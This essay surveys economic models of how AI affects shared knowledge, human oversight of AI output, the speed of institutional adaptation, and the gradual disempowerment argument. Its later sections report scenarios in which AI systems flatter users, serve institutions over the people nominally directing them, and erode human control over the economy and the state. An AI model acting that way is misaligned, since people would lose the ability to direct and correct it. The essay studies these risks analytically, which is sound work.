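Welfare rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate. At first the advice helps a lot with individual claims and does little damage to the common stock. Later, further accuracy improves each decision less, and the stock is low enough that each loss does significant harm. In this example, welfare peaks at an accuracy of about 0.35, and the high outcome disappears at about 0.65. As accuracy crosses that second threshold, the long-run share of good decisions drops from about half to zero.

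The first people to get the advice benefit from it. If its accuracy jumps from 0 to 0.7 when the stock of knowledge is 3.8, the chance of a good decision rises from 65% to 77%. For the next three generations it is 71%, 67% and 64%, so the fourth generation to use the AI is the first to do worse than people did before it arrived. Without the advice, members of that generation would have a 54% chance, so none of them has a reason to give it up.

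### How likely are these conditions?

An elasticity of 4 is high. It means a 10% fall in the return to effort makes people cut their effort by about a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the result depends on this number and that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it.

The required elasticity also depends on how effort turns into shared knowledge. If only sustained work produces anything worth passing on, so that contributions grow with the square of effort, an elasticity above 2 is enough to make collapse an attractor. If even half-hearted work contributes a good deal, the threshold is above 4.

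Below the threshold, better AI still erodes general knowledge, but the stock settles at a lower positive level and recovers if people go back to learning for themselves. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example of work where learning is "sticky" in this way. Even there, the stock approaches zero if the accuracy of AI advice grows without limit.

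The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi caution that some of this reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. And researchers can't estimate the elasticity from a drop in questions unless they also know how far the private return to working things out fell.

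### A ban followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise to it. For the case with a tipping point, they derive a two-phase policy. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so people have to learn for themselves and the stock of knowledge recovers. Once the stock is large enough, the regulator allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare.

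Suppose the regulator in the example acts only when the stock has fallen to 0.05. Capping accuracy at 0.35 immediately would fail, because the stock is already below the tipping point for that accuracy, which is 0.075. Banning AI advice lowers the tipping point to 0.01, so the stock grows, and after seven periods it is large enough for the regulator to replace the ban with the cap. If the stock had already fallen below 0.01, even a permanent ban would not let it recover.

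The policy is optimal only by a standard that ignores the transition. Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so the time spent under a ban of any finite length doesn't affect the ranking. In practice, the ban's length would matter a great deal. The model doesn't specify how long a period is, so seven periods could be seven years, or two centuries if each period is a 30-year career. The regulator would also have to know the size of the stock and where the tipping point lies. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible.

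Better sharing of what people learn has none of these drawbacks and, in the model, always raises welfare. In the example, doubling the number of caseworkers who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable from about 0.65 to 0.79. The returns diminish quickly, though, because this threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share. An employer could also pay staff to write up difficult cases, which would reward them directly for helping others.

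### People who keep contributing anyway

In a reply essay, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the collapse depends on the kind of people the model assumes. In the model, every generation consists of identical people who live for one period and learn only for their own benefit. Real generations overlap, and some older people devote themselves to passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help raising children is one anthropological theory of why humans live so long. AI advice doesn't weaken these people's reasons for contributing, so the stock of knowledge would never fall to zero.

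The mathematics supports her on that point, and she notes that Acemoglu and colleagues prove a version of it themselves. They add a fixed inflow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort, meant to represent knowledge generated by AI. AI already produces such knowledge in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. With any such inflow, zero general knowledge is no longer a steady state, but the lowest steady state falls as AI advice becomes more accurate.

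The effect depends on the size of the inflow. In the example, suppose dedicated experts keep supplying 1% of what everyone contributed before AI. Even if AI advice becomes almost perfect and everyone else stops learning, the stock settles at about 1.4 and 76% of decisions are good, compared with 65% before AI. If the experts supply only 0.1%, the stock settles at about 0.5 and 52% of decisions are good. The percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the example shows that a small group could reverse the model's conclusion about welfare as well as prevent a total collapse, which makes Robbins's objection more than a technical point about whether the stock reaches zero.

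Its weak spot is the assumption of a fixed inflow, which depends on the supply of experts. Robbins's grandmothers spent decades acquiring their judgement, and much of that learning presumably benefited them personally at the time. If AI removes young people's reason to learn, there will be fewer such experts a generation later, and the inflow will shrink.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a similar process in an overlapping-generations model. People are novices in the first half of life and experts in the second. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill level. When machines take over more of the entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices for each project, and the other novices work for less skilled experts.

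Suppose 60 novices out of 100 work for experts with a skill of 10 and the other 40 for experts with a skill of 6. The next generation's average skill is then 8.4. If automation reverses those proportions, the average is 7.6, although no novice has lost a job. Output rises at first because the machines are productive, but then grows more slowly. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

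Overlapping generations therefore don't guarantee a steady supply of knowledge. Ide also finds that automation can speed up learning if it saves the best experts enough time to take on more projects and, in total, more novices. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that researchers haven't yet tracked where the displaced novices go.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

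Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, raise a similar concern about oversight. They argue that the present "human-in-the-loop" equilibrium, in which people check what AI systems produce, is "dynamically unstable" for two reasons. AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts, and existing experts' corrections to AI output become training data for the systems that will replace them.

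Their core model describes the first process with an equation for the stock of human experience, S:

rate of change of S = T + P − d × S.

T is the time people spend on work that builds experience, P is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. The cost of checking a task is proportional to the time before its errors become apparent, divided by S.

With T = 0.5, P = 0 and d = 0.1 per year, experience settles at 5. If AI halves T, experience falls towards 2.5, getting halfway there in about seven years. An office that could check decisions whose errors surfaced within ten months will eventually be able to check only those whose errors surface within five. Simulated practice could make up the difference if P rose to 0.25.

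Catalini and colleagues assume that AI reduces junior work, and derive from this that people gain less experience and checking becomes more expensive. They cite some evidence for the assumption from Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces people's work.

Catalini and colleagues assert the instability but don't prove it. In fact, they prove that, for any given amounts of work and practice, experience has a single steady state and returns to it from any starting point. More automation erodes experience by lowering that steady state, but the steady state remains stable, and restoring junior work would restore the experience. Their model could have a tipping point like the one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model only if a loss of experience caused further automation. In the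 core model it doesn't, because firms automate a task whenever a machine is cheaper than a worker, whether or not anyone can check the result.

The second process, in which experts train their replacements, could be part of a feedback loop, but Catalini and colleagues leave it out of the core model to keep the mathematics manageable. They argue that each expert will sell her knowledge because a competitor would sell it if she refused. This is plausible where many people know the same things, but less so for a small group of specialists with a strong professional body. They also describe "hollow" and "augmented" long-run outcomes for the whole economy, but only sketch the argument and leave the full treatment to a later version.

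They do briefly derive a third claim, that firms which bear only part of the damage from AI errors will spend too little on checking. This is another externality, and it supports their proposal to make firms liable for more of the damage. The rest of the core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so it is not a full equilibrium analysis.

### Drift that nobody can profitably stop

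An externality explains how an institution can decline without malice or error. The NASA engineers didn't see where their decisions were leading, and the leaders in models of democratic backsliding gain from the damage they do. A caseworker who relies on AI advice may foresee the decline and regret it, but her own effort is too small to change it, as with the norm of careful checking.

Better information may even speed up the decline. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so a caseworker who wrongly believes that her colleagues' understanding of the rules is still sound will work harder than one who knows it has decayed. Similarly, cooperation in Greif and Laitin's repeated game lasted only as long as the players didn't notice that its benefits were shrinking.

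The argument depends on each decision-maker bearing only a small share of the later losses. If one national agency employed all the caseworkers and expected to do so for decades, it would bear most of the losses from their learning less. A patient agency would then have reason to limit the use of AI advice or to pay for contributions to shared knowledge. It might still protect that knowledge too little if other organisations also relied on it, or if claimants bore the losses.

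As in the model of the checking norm, the equilibrium determines only what people do at each level of the stock, so the drift also depends on an assumed law of motion. If people followed a rule of thumb that gave the same levels of effort, the stock would follow the same path. But the equilibrium explains why people don't change course, and it gives a way to predict how they would respond to a cap or a payment.

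The model also holds preferences fixed. Some caseworkers work through difficult files out of curiosity or professional pride, which makes their effort less sensitive to its private return. If people who have always used AI advice care less about working things out, the elasticity of effort will rise over time. A profession could then start with an elasticity of 3, at which collapse isn't an attractor, and later pass 4 even if the AI doesn't improve.

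The model's rules stay the same too, unless a regulator intervenes from outside. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that present market rules reward private prediction over shared knowledge, which a model with fixed rules leaves out. A more specific case is the minimum years of medical training, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention as something that keeps effort from falling too far. The bodies that set such requirements may shorten them as AI improves, because long training looks wasteful when AI gives good advice. Researchers could check this by comparing changes in training requirements between professions that adopt AI early and those that adopt it late. If the early adopters cut theirs first, modelers would have to treat the elasticity of effort as a state variable as well.

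## Fast AI adoption: when a system cannot keep up with a moving equilibrium

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of shared knowledge, each level of AI accuracy has its own steady state. An analyst who moves from one steady state to the next as AI improves assumes that knowledge settles each time before AI improves further. If AI improves too quickly for that, society's knowledge will lag behind the moving steady state. Under some conditions, a system can permanently stop following such a state, even though the state never disappears.

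### When it is safe to assume equilibrium

Bouchaud's distinction between fast and slow change implies that it is safe to assume equilibrium only when behaviour adjusts much faster than conditions change. Suppose the benefits office keeps getting new versions of its AI system, each with slightly different faults. This creates a gap between the errors that caseworkers know how to look for and the errors the system now makes. Training closes the gap at a yearly rate of 40% of its size, while new versions widen it by r a year. The gap settles where the two balance, at r/0.4. If r is 0.02, the gap is only 0.05, and the analyst can assume that training is up to date with little error. If r is 0.2, the gap is 0.5, and the assumption is poor.

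More generally, a system can keep up with a moving equilibrium only if conditions drift much more slowly than its slowest relevant process of adjustment. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, warn that there is no reason to expect a given system to meet this requirement, and that the speed of drift can be hard to define. When a system does meet it, researchers can study the system as a series of "frozen" snapshots, each with its conditions held constant, according to Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*.

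### Rate-induced tipping

Climate scientists and ecologists use "tipping" to mean a large change that is often hard to reverse. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three causes. A stable state can disappear as conditions change, as the high-knowledge outcome did once AI advice became accurate enough. Random shocks can push a system out of a state that is still stable, as when simultaneous errors ended the checking convention. Conditions can also change so fast that the system cannot keep up with a moving stable state, which is called rate-induced tipping.

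The standard example has two equations:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

dλ/dt = r.

Here x is the state of the system, and λ is an outside condition that grows at a constant speed r. With μ = 1 and λ held fixed at any value, the system has a stable rest point at x = −λ − 1 and an unstable one at x = −λ + 1, which marks the edge of the stable point's basin. As λ grows, both points move down at speed r, and x must also fall to stay in the basin.

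It helps to measure x relative to the moving points. Let y = x + λ, so that

dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

The frozen equilibrium is now always at y = −1 and the edge of its basin at y = 1. With r = 0.5, y settles at −0.71, so the system follows the moving equilibrium at a fixed lag of 0.29. With r = 0.9, y settles at −0.32. With r above 1, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the system keeps falling further behind, crosses the edge and never comes back. At r = 1.2, a system that starts at the frozen equilibrium reaches the edge after about five units of time.

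No snapshot would reveal the danger. Whatever the value of λ, the frozen equilibrium exists and pulls the system back equally strongly after a small disturbance. But the equation for y does reveal it, because its two rest points merge when r reaches 1 and then vanish. The tools of equilibrium analysis can therefore find the critical speed, as long as the analyst puts the speed into the model. (Arthur's complexity economics would count the lagging system as out of equilibrium all along.)

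The critical speed also depends on where the system starts. If a recent shock has pushed it to y = 0.5, it can keep up only at speeds below 0.75.

AI adoption must stop rising once an office has handed all its letters over to AI. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) gives a formula for the critical speed when λ levels off along an S-shaped curve. The table applies that formula to shifts of different sizes, again with μ = 1.

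| Total shift in λ | Critical peak speed | Critical time from 10% to 90% of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | no limit | none |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 8.8 |

A small shift is safe at any speed because the old state still lies inside the new basin. A larger shift is safe only if it takes longer than the time in the last column.

### A speed limit or a cap

The benefits office can tip in the same way if its staff learn about new errors partly from the ones they catch. The further behind they are, the fewer they catch. Suppose the gap changes at the rate

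r − 0.4 × g × (1 − g).

For small gaps, this is almost the same as before. But training now closes the gap by at most 0.1 a year, a rate it reaches when g is 0.5. Beyond a gap of 1, the staff forget more than they learn. This is the standard example in different units.

If new versions widen the gap by 0.075 a year, it settles at 0.25. If they widen it by 0.2 a year, it passes 1 after just under eight years and then keeps growing even if the AI system stops changing. A pause after seven years would let the staff catch up completely, but a pause after nine would be too late. The total change can be the same in both cases, since a change of 2 takes 27 years at the lower speed and ten at the higher one.

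An inspector who timed how quickly the staff closed small gaps would overestimate what they could handle. She would measure a rate of 40% a year and might conclude that the gap stays below 1 as long as r is below 0.4, but the true limit is 0.1. Ashwin and colleagues find the same fourfold error when they apply a straight-line approximation to the standard example.

Slowing AI adoption only postpones a collapse if the good steady state disappears at some level of AI use. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people keep their capacity to adapt by working things out for themselves, and the high-capacity steady state no longer exists below a critical amount of such work. A regulator would therefore need to cap AI use. If the speed of adoption were the problem instead, she could allow the same eventual level of use but spread its arrival over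 more years.

### When slower adoption does better

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, asks how much it matters for workers whether AI arrives quickly or slowly. In this model, AI eventually takes over 35% of labour tasks whatever the speed of adoption. Displaced workers join a queue to retrain and find new jobs, and may give up and leave the labour force for good. Adjustment capacity, Z, is the largest share of the workforce that can get through the queue in a year. If U is the share now waiting, the share that gets through is

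Z × (1 − exp(−1.26 × U/Z)).

In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce. A worker takes about nine and a half months on average when almost nobody is waiting. If the queue stays at 2% of the workforce, the average rises to 15 months, and at 8% it is about three years.

Levy Yeyati compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption with one that takes 4.4 years. At their peaks, the slow one displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year and the fast one 8.75%. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slow transition and 26% in the fast one.

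The fast transition also brings the productivity gains sooner. Whether it is worthwhile depends on their size and on the available capacity. The table shows the total gain in labour productivity needed for the fast transition to break even. The welfare measure places some value on the time of people who no longer work.

| Capacity (% of workforce per year) | Gain needed for welfare | Gain needed for market output |
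|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Slower adoption does better whenever the gain is below this threshold. The required gain falls again at the lowest capacity because many workers would leave even in the slow transition. Levy Yeyati uses outside estimates of the gain that range from 1.4% to 9.4%, so at the main capacity either fast or slow adoption could produce higher welfare. More capable AI wouldn't necessarily make fast adoption the better choice, since it might also automate more work. If AI eventually takes over 45% of tasks, the gain needed for fast adoption to produce higher welfare rises from 7.2% to 9.9%.

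Workers in this model foresee the whole transition and make the best choice available to them, so the growing queue is part of an equilibrium path. Adoption can still be too fast, because a firm that displaces a worker doesn't pay for the delay she causes others in the queue. That delay costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings at the peak of the slow transition, and 0.46 five years later.

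In the model, faster adoption lengthens the queue smoothly, with no critical speed at which the labour market tips. The lasting damage follows from Levy Yeyati's assumption that people who leave don't return. The capacity figures are also assumed, and Levy Yeyati considers measuring them the next step.

### How quickly laws and training adapt

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers can now also improve a model by using more computation when it runs, so these thresholds may miss some capable systems.

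The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline for the European Union's main AI law runs from the proposal in 2021 to publication in 2024 and full effect in August 2028. Technical standards, which give companies and auditors requirements to check systems against, have also been slow. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

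But the same institutions can act within months. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025 and the Council gave final approval in June 2026. The law postponed rules and also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU therefore has no single speed of adjustment to put into a model.

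Evidence on training is thinner. The figure of nine and a half months in Levy Yeyati's model comes from American records of displaced workers who completed publicly funded training and found work. It doesn't measure how quickly colleges can add places or rewrite courses when the technology changes.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a way to measure such delays for AI-controlled robots. Governments would time how long they take to get reliable data on a deployment, then to adopt an enforceable or funded response, and then to get help to the people affected. Liu gives no measurements but suggests triggering an official review when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. These thresholds are only illustrative, but a trigger of this kind depends on the speed of change, unlike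 a cap on the number of robots.

### From ecosystems to institutions

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, think rate-induced tipping may be common in society and give AI regulation as an example. In their model, x measures how well a system is working. For the benefits office, it could be an index of how reliably reviewers catch faulty letters. The outside condition, E, would be the AI system now in use, and a third quantity, ε, would be the version that the office's training and guidelines were written for. The office moves ε towards E at a rate α, while E moves away at speed r. The mismatch settles at r/α, and then

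dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (r/α)².

With no outside change, x settles at 1. When the rate of outside change, r, is half the critical speed α, x settles at 0.87, and when r is 90% of α, at 0.44. Once r exceeds α, x no longer settles. An office already facing change at half the critical speed could therefore look almost healthy. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that AI develops many orders of magnitude faster than regulators adapt, but they don't measure either speed.

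The model also assumes that the system has no effect on the outside condition. That is reasonable for one office, which hardly influences how fast AI improves. It is less reasonable for a country, whose government can slow adoption and whose employers may hand over more work as their staff lose skill. The model of a country should therefore treat adoption as a state variable. Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters aren't outside conditions either, because the institution changes them.

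Direct evidence of rate-induced tipping is scarce even in ecology, where researchers reported some of the first examples. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) leaves open whether most tipping in nature is rate-induced, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that nobody had explicitly tested for it in forests.

*Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) gives a rare institutional example. Membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983, then fell to 213,000 by 2023. In the model, membership grows when it is above a threshold and shrinks when it is below, and the threshold rises over time. The fitted curve stays within 8% of the data and predicts that the cooperatives will die out in 2051.

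However, Yoshioka infers the threshold from the membership figures by fitting seven parameters to 12 data points. The fitted threshold is only one member below the model's maximum membership of about 1.59 million. Even a slow rise would have left the cooperatives almost no margin, so the case is weak evidence that speed caused the decline.

A better test would hold the total change constant. An agency could randomly assign offices to adopt the same AI system over either one year or five. Several years after both groups had finished, it would compare how well their reviewers catch errors. If the fast group did worse at first but caught up, fast adoption had caused only a temporary lag. If it still did worse in otherwise similar conditions, the speed of adoption had lasting effects.

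### Warning signals

When a stable state is about to disappear, its pull usually weakens. As in Bouchaud's simple picture of adjustment, the system then recovers more slowly and fluctuates more. Deviations in consecutive years also become more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.61 when the pull is 0.5 per year and 0.98 when it is 0.02. Researchers look for these changes as early warnings that the state may disappear.

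These signals are unreliable for rate-induced tipping. In simulations, they rose both in systems that went on to tip and in systems that didn't (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, 2026). The standard example suggests a reason. At r = 0.9, the lagging system recovers from small shocks at less than a third of its normal rate, but it will never tip if r stays at 0.9.

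Nathaniel and colleagues propose a signal that accounts for the changing outside condition and rises when the system stops following its moving stable state. It did better in their simulations of rate-induced tipping, including a simple model of Atlantic ocean circulation. They also tested their general approach on real data from bacteria, plant cells, the human voice, the ancient climate and a 1996 power blackout. Warning signals have shown some promise in biology and engineering, but none of these tests involved an institution.

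Many of these methods need long, detailed records, which Hastings and colleagues say ecologists often lack. Twelve membership counts over 60 years would be far too few for them. Reviews of AI output are a more promising source of data because software can log thousands of them a day.

An office could measure its lag more directly by planting two sets of equally subtle errors, one typical of the AI version its staff trained on and one typical of the current version. If reviewers catch 70% of the old errors and 50% of the new ones, and the difference grows with each update, training is falling behind. The office could then keep one team on the current version for six months. If that team's catch rate for the new errors recovers, slower updates may be enough; otherwise, the staff will need retraining before the next version arrives.

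## Human influence over the economy and the state: the gradual disempowerment argument

An agency can slow its AI updates or retrain its staff only if someone in charge wants reliable decisions and has the power to insist on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose that power over whole economies and states. They think large institutions have served people reasonably well partly because those institutions depended on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

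### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions can't run without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly because companies need their labour.

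Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a government can spend 10 on a citizen's education. If the education raises her output by 40 and the tax rate is 30%, the government gets 12 back, so it pays even if it cares only about its budget and she has no vote. If AI takes over so much work that education raises her output by only 20, the government gets 6 back. It then loses 4 on the education, so it will pay only if elections make pleasing voters worth at least that much to it.

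Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens. The comparison supports the argument that such governments tend to become less responsive to their citizens, but it doesn't show that they inevitably do. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one.

Ideas have also depended on people to spread, which has limited harmful ones. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

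None of this requires an AI system to seek power. In the milder outcome, people get richer while they decide less and less. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

### Which steps are equilibrium claims?

The education example is comparative statics, like the example of the caseworker deciding whether to review a letter. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the government's need for its citizens is a quasi-parameter if the government's own use of AI reduces that need.

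Kulveit and colleagues also claim that organisations that resist handing decisions to AI will be outcompeted by those that don't. This could describe a strategic equilibrium, in which each manager hands over decisions because she would otherwise lose customers, even if all the managers would prefer to keep control. But the claim could also be true if no manager ever changed her mind. If companies that hand over control start with 10% of the market and grow 5% a year faster than the others, they will have half the market after 45 years, or after 12 years if they grow 20% faster. Company records could distinguish these explanations, because in the first individual companies change how they work, and in the second the companies that keep control shrink. They shrink only if their rivals' advantage keeps compounding, since a company that earns slightly less each year can carry on.

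Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which gives employers another reason to automate those jobs. Suppose training costs 10 and is worth 30 if the job survives, and the job survives only if enough students train for it. A student trains if she thinks the job has more than a one in three chance of surviving. Everyone training and nobody training are then both equilibria.

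The gradual disempowerment argument describes a process in which losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for laws that help them replace more. Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to support people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic power over those people just as it stops depending on their taxes.

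Whether such spillovers cause a lasting decline depends on what pulls the other way. Let x be the loss of human influence over the economy and y the loss over the state. Suppose a fifth of each loss heals every year, while a fraction k of the other loss spills over:

next x = 0.8x + ky,

next y = 0.8y + kx.

If people lose 0.1 of their influence over the economy and none over the state, and k is 0.1, both losses are below 0.02 after ten years. If k is 0.3, both are about 0.13 and still growing. Losses eventually shrink if k is below 0.2 and grow if it is above, because spillover and recovery are equally strong at 0.2. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of spillover, such as the tobacco industry's influence on both policy and public attitudes, but they don't estimate how strong spillover is or how fast influence recovers.

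Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects AI to provoke political movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflict, any of which could reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it would weaken. They argue that automated security forces could predict unrest and, unlike some soldiers, would not refuse orders. This suggests that recovery would be slower once automation is far advanced, but it doesn't explain why earlier resistance would fail.

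### Races between a few players

Earlier game-theoretic work in AI safety mostly studied races and bargains between a few identifiable players. Suppose, for example, that two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time. A hasty winner has a 30% chance of causing an accident that destroys the prize.

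Two careful companies can expect 50 each. If one becomes hasty, it can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, while its careful rival can expect only 20. If both are hasty, each can expect 35. Each company therefore does better by being hasty, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful.

Such a model can show why rivals take risks that neither wants, and what an agreement would be worth to them. But it assumes that each company's owners decide what the company does and collect its winnings. It can't show owners losing control of a company that keeps winning, or a state ceasing to respond to its citizens, because the modeller has fixed the players and their powers. In 2023, Critch and Russell described a slow handover in which automated companies trade mainly with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues extend that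 concern to culture and the state.

### Why wouldn't the people in charge stop it?

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost their own power. He assumes that AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its users want and tells them the truth. These people would then have excellent AI advisers to warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. Davidson adds that people would still own capital after wages disappeared and could have AI invest it for them.

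He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson thinks the leaders would very likely face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last. Suppose the two companies compete for a new prize every year, and each threatens to be hasty forever if the other is hasty once. With a discount factor of β, staying careful is worth 50/(1 − β) and switching to haste is worth 56 + 35β/(1 − β). Staying careful is better if β is above 0.29, which is a low threshold. At β = 0.9, the agreement survives even if each company takes 11 years to notice that the other has broken it.

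The agreement fails, however, if a one-year lead is enough to drive the rival out for good. A company that broke it would then get 56 in the first year and 100 in every later year, which is better than 50 a year however patient the company is. The winning company's owners would still have their power, so a decisive lead supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated power. For the winners to lose control as well, an organisation's success would have to stop giving power to the people who run it.

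### Whom would the AI systems serve?

In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit argues that AI systems working for an institution will serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. He thinks leaders often serve their organisations more than they control them. If the American government's AI systems served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems recommended. If the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist.

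Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. One possible answer is that officials keep their jobs by serving the institution. A board might dismiss a chief executive who redirected the company's AI systems to protect her own position, and investors might leave a company whose board allowed it. Each person could then do best by going along, even if all would be better off with more control. That would be a strategic equilibrium, but Kulveit doesn't work out the payoffs in the comment.

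Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power through a slow, unnoticed process. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and opponents later overthrew James II. The monarchy shows that formal and real power can separate, but force played a large part in that separation.

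Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about culture. Davidson expects wealthy people to shape it through what they buy, and others to copy people who are visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want to buy in the first place. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of shared knowledge holds preferences fixed, as do most other equilibrium models of drift. If AI-written culture persuaded people to want less control, each person could correctly follow her new preferences while giving up something she would once have defended.

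Davidson builds such a case against his own position. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling truthful ones and come to believe their own reassurances. Rival governments want a deal, but none trusts another's AI system to inspect its own, because nobody has verified the inspecting system. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, but still thinks changes on that scale unlikely.

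He also suggests leaving much of the work on this risk until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable if they can easily reverse the early losses. But delay can make those losses much harder to reverse, as it did in the benefits office.

### Personal AI representatives

The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues list include AI delegates that would advocate for individual people's interests. Kulveit has since argued that such delegates would help but would not restore the balance, because companies and governments would have them too.

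Today a large company can hire a better lawyer than a citizen can, but both lawyers are human, which limits the gap between them. Suppose the company's lawyer is twice as capable as the citizen's, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its lawyer's ability. The citizen wins a third of the time. If both sides use AI instead, and the company can afford a system 100 times as capable as the citizen's, she wins about 1% of the time. Her AI may be far better than any lawyer she could have hired, but she is worse off in the dispute.

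That example assumes that extra computing power keeps improving a side's chances. If both systems find the strongest legal arguments and a judge weighs them fairly, the company's extra spending helps it little. Kulveit calls for research on how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, since nobody has a good theory of this yet.

He also expects a company's AI systems to coordinate more easily than those of millions of citizens with different goals. He concludes that people would need both better technology and a state committed to protecting their power. But his argument implies that the state will have less reason to protect that power as AI advances, so citizens would have to secure this protection while the state still depends on them.

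### Counting the coalitions that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, try to measure the loss of human influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if the group chooses an option whenever all the coalition's members prefer it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

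Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average number of people per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
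| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The average falls by the same amount with each replacement, but the balance of power changes abruptly. As long as three people remain, they can win any vote if they agree, but after the third replacement the AI members have that power. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so the shift is visible only in their composition.

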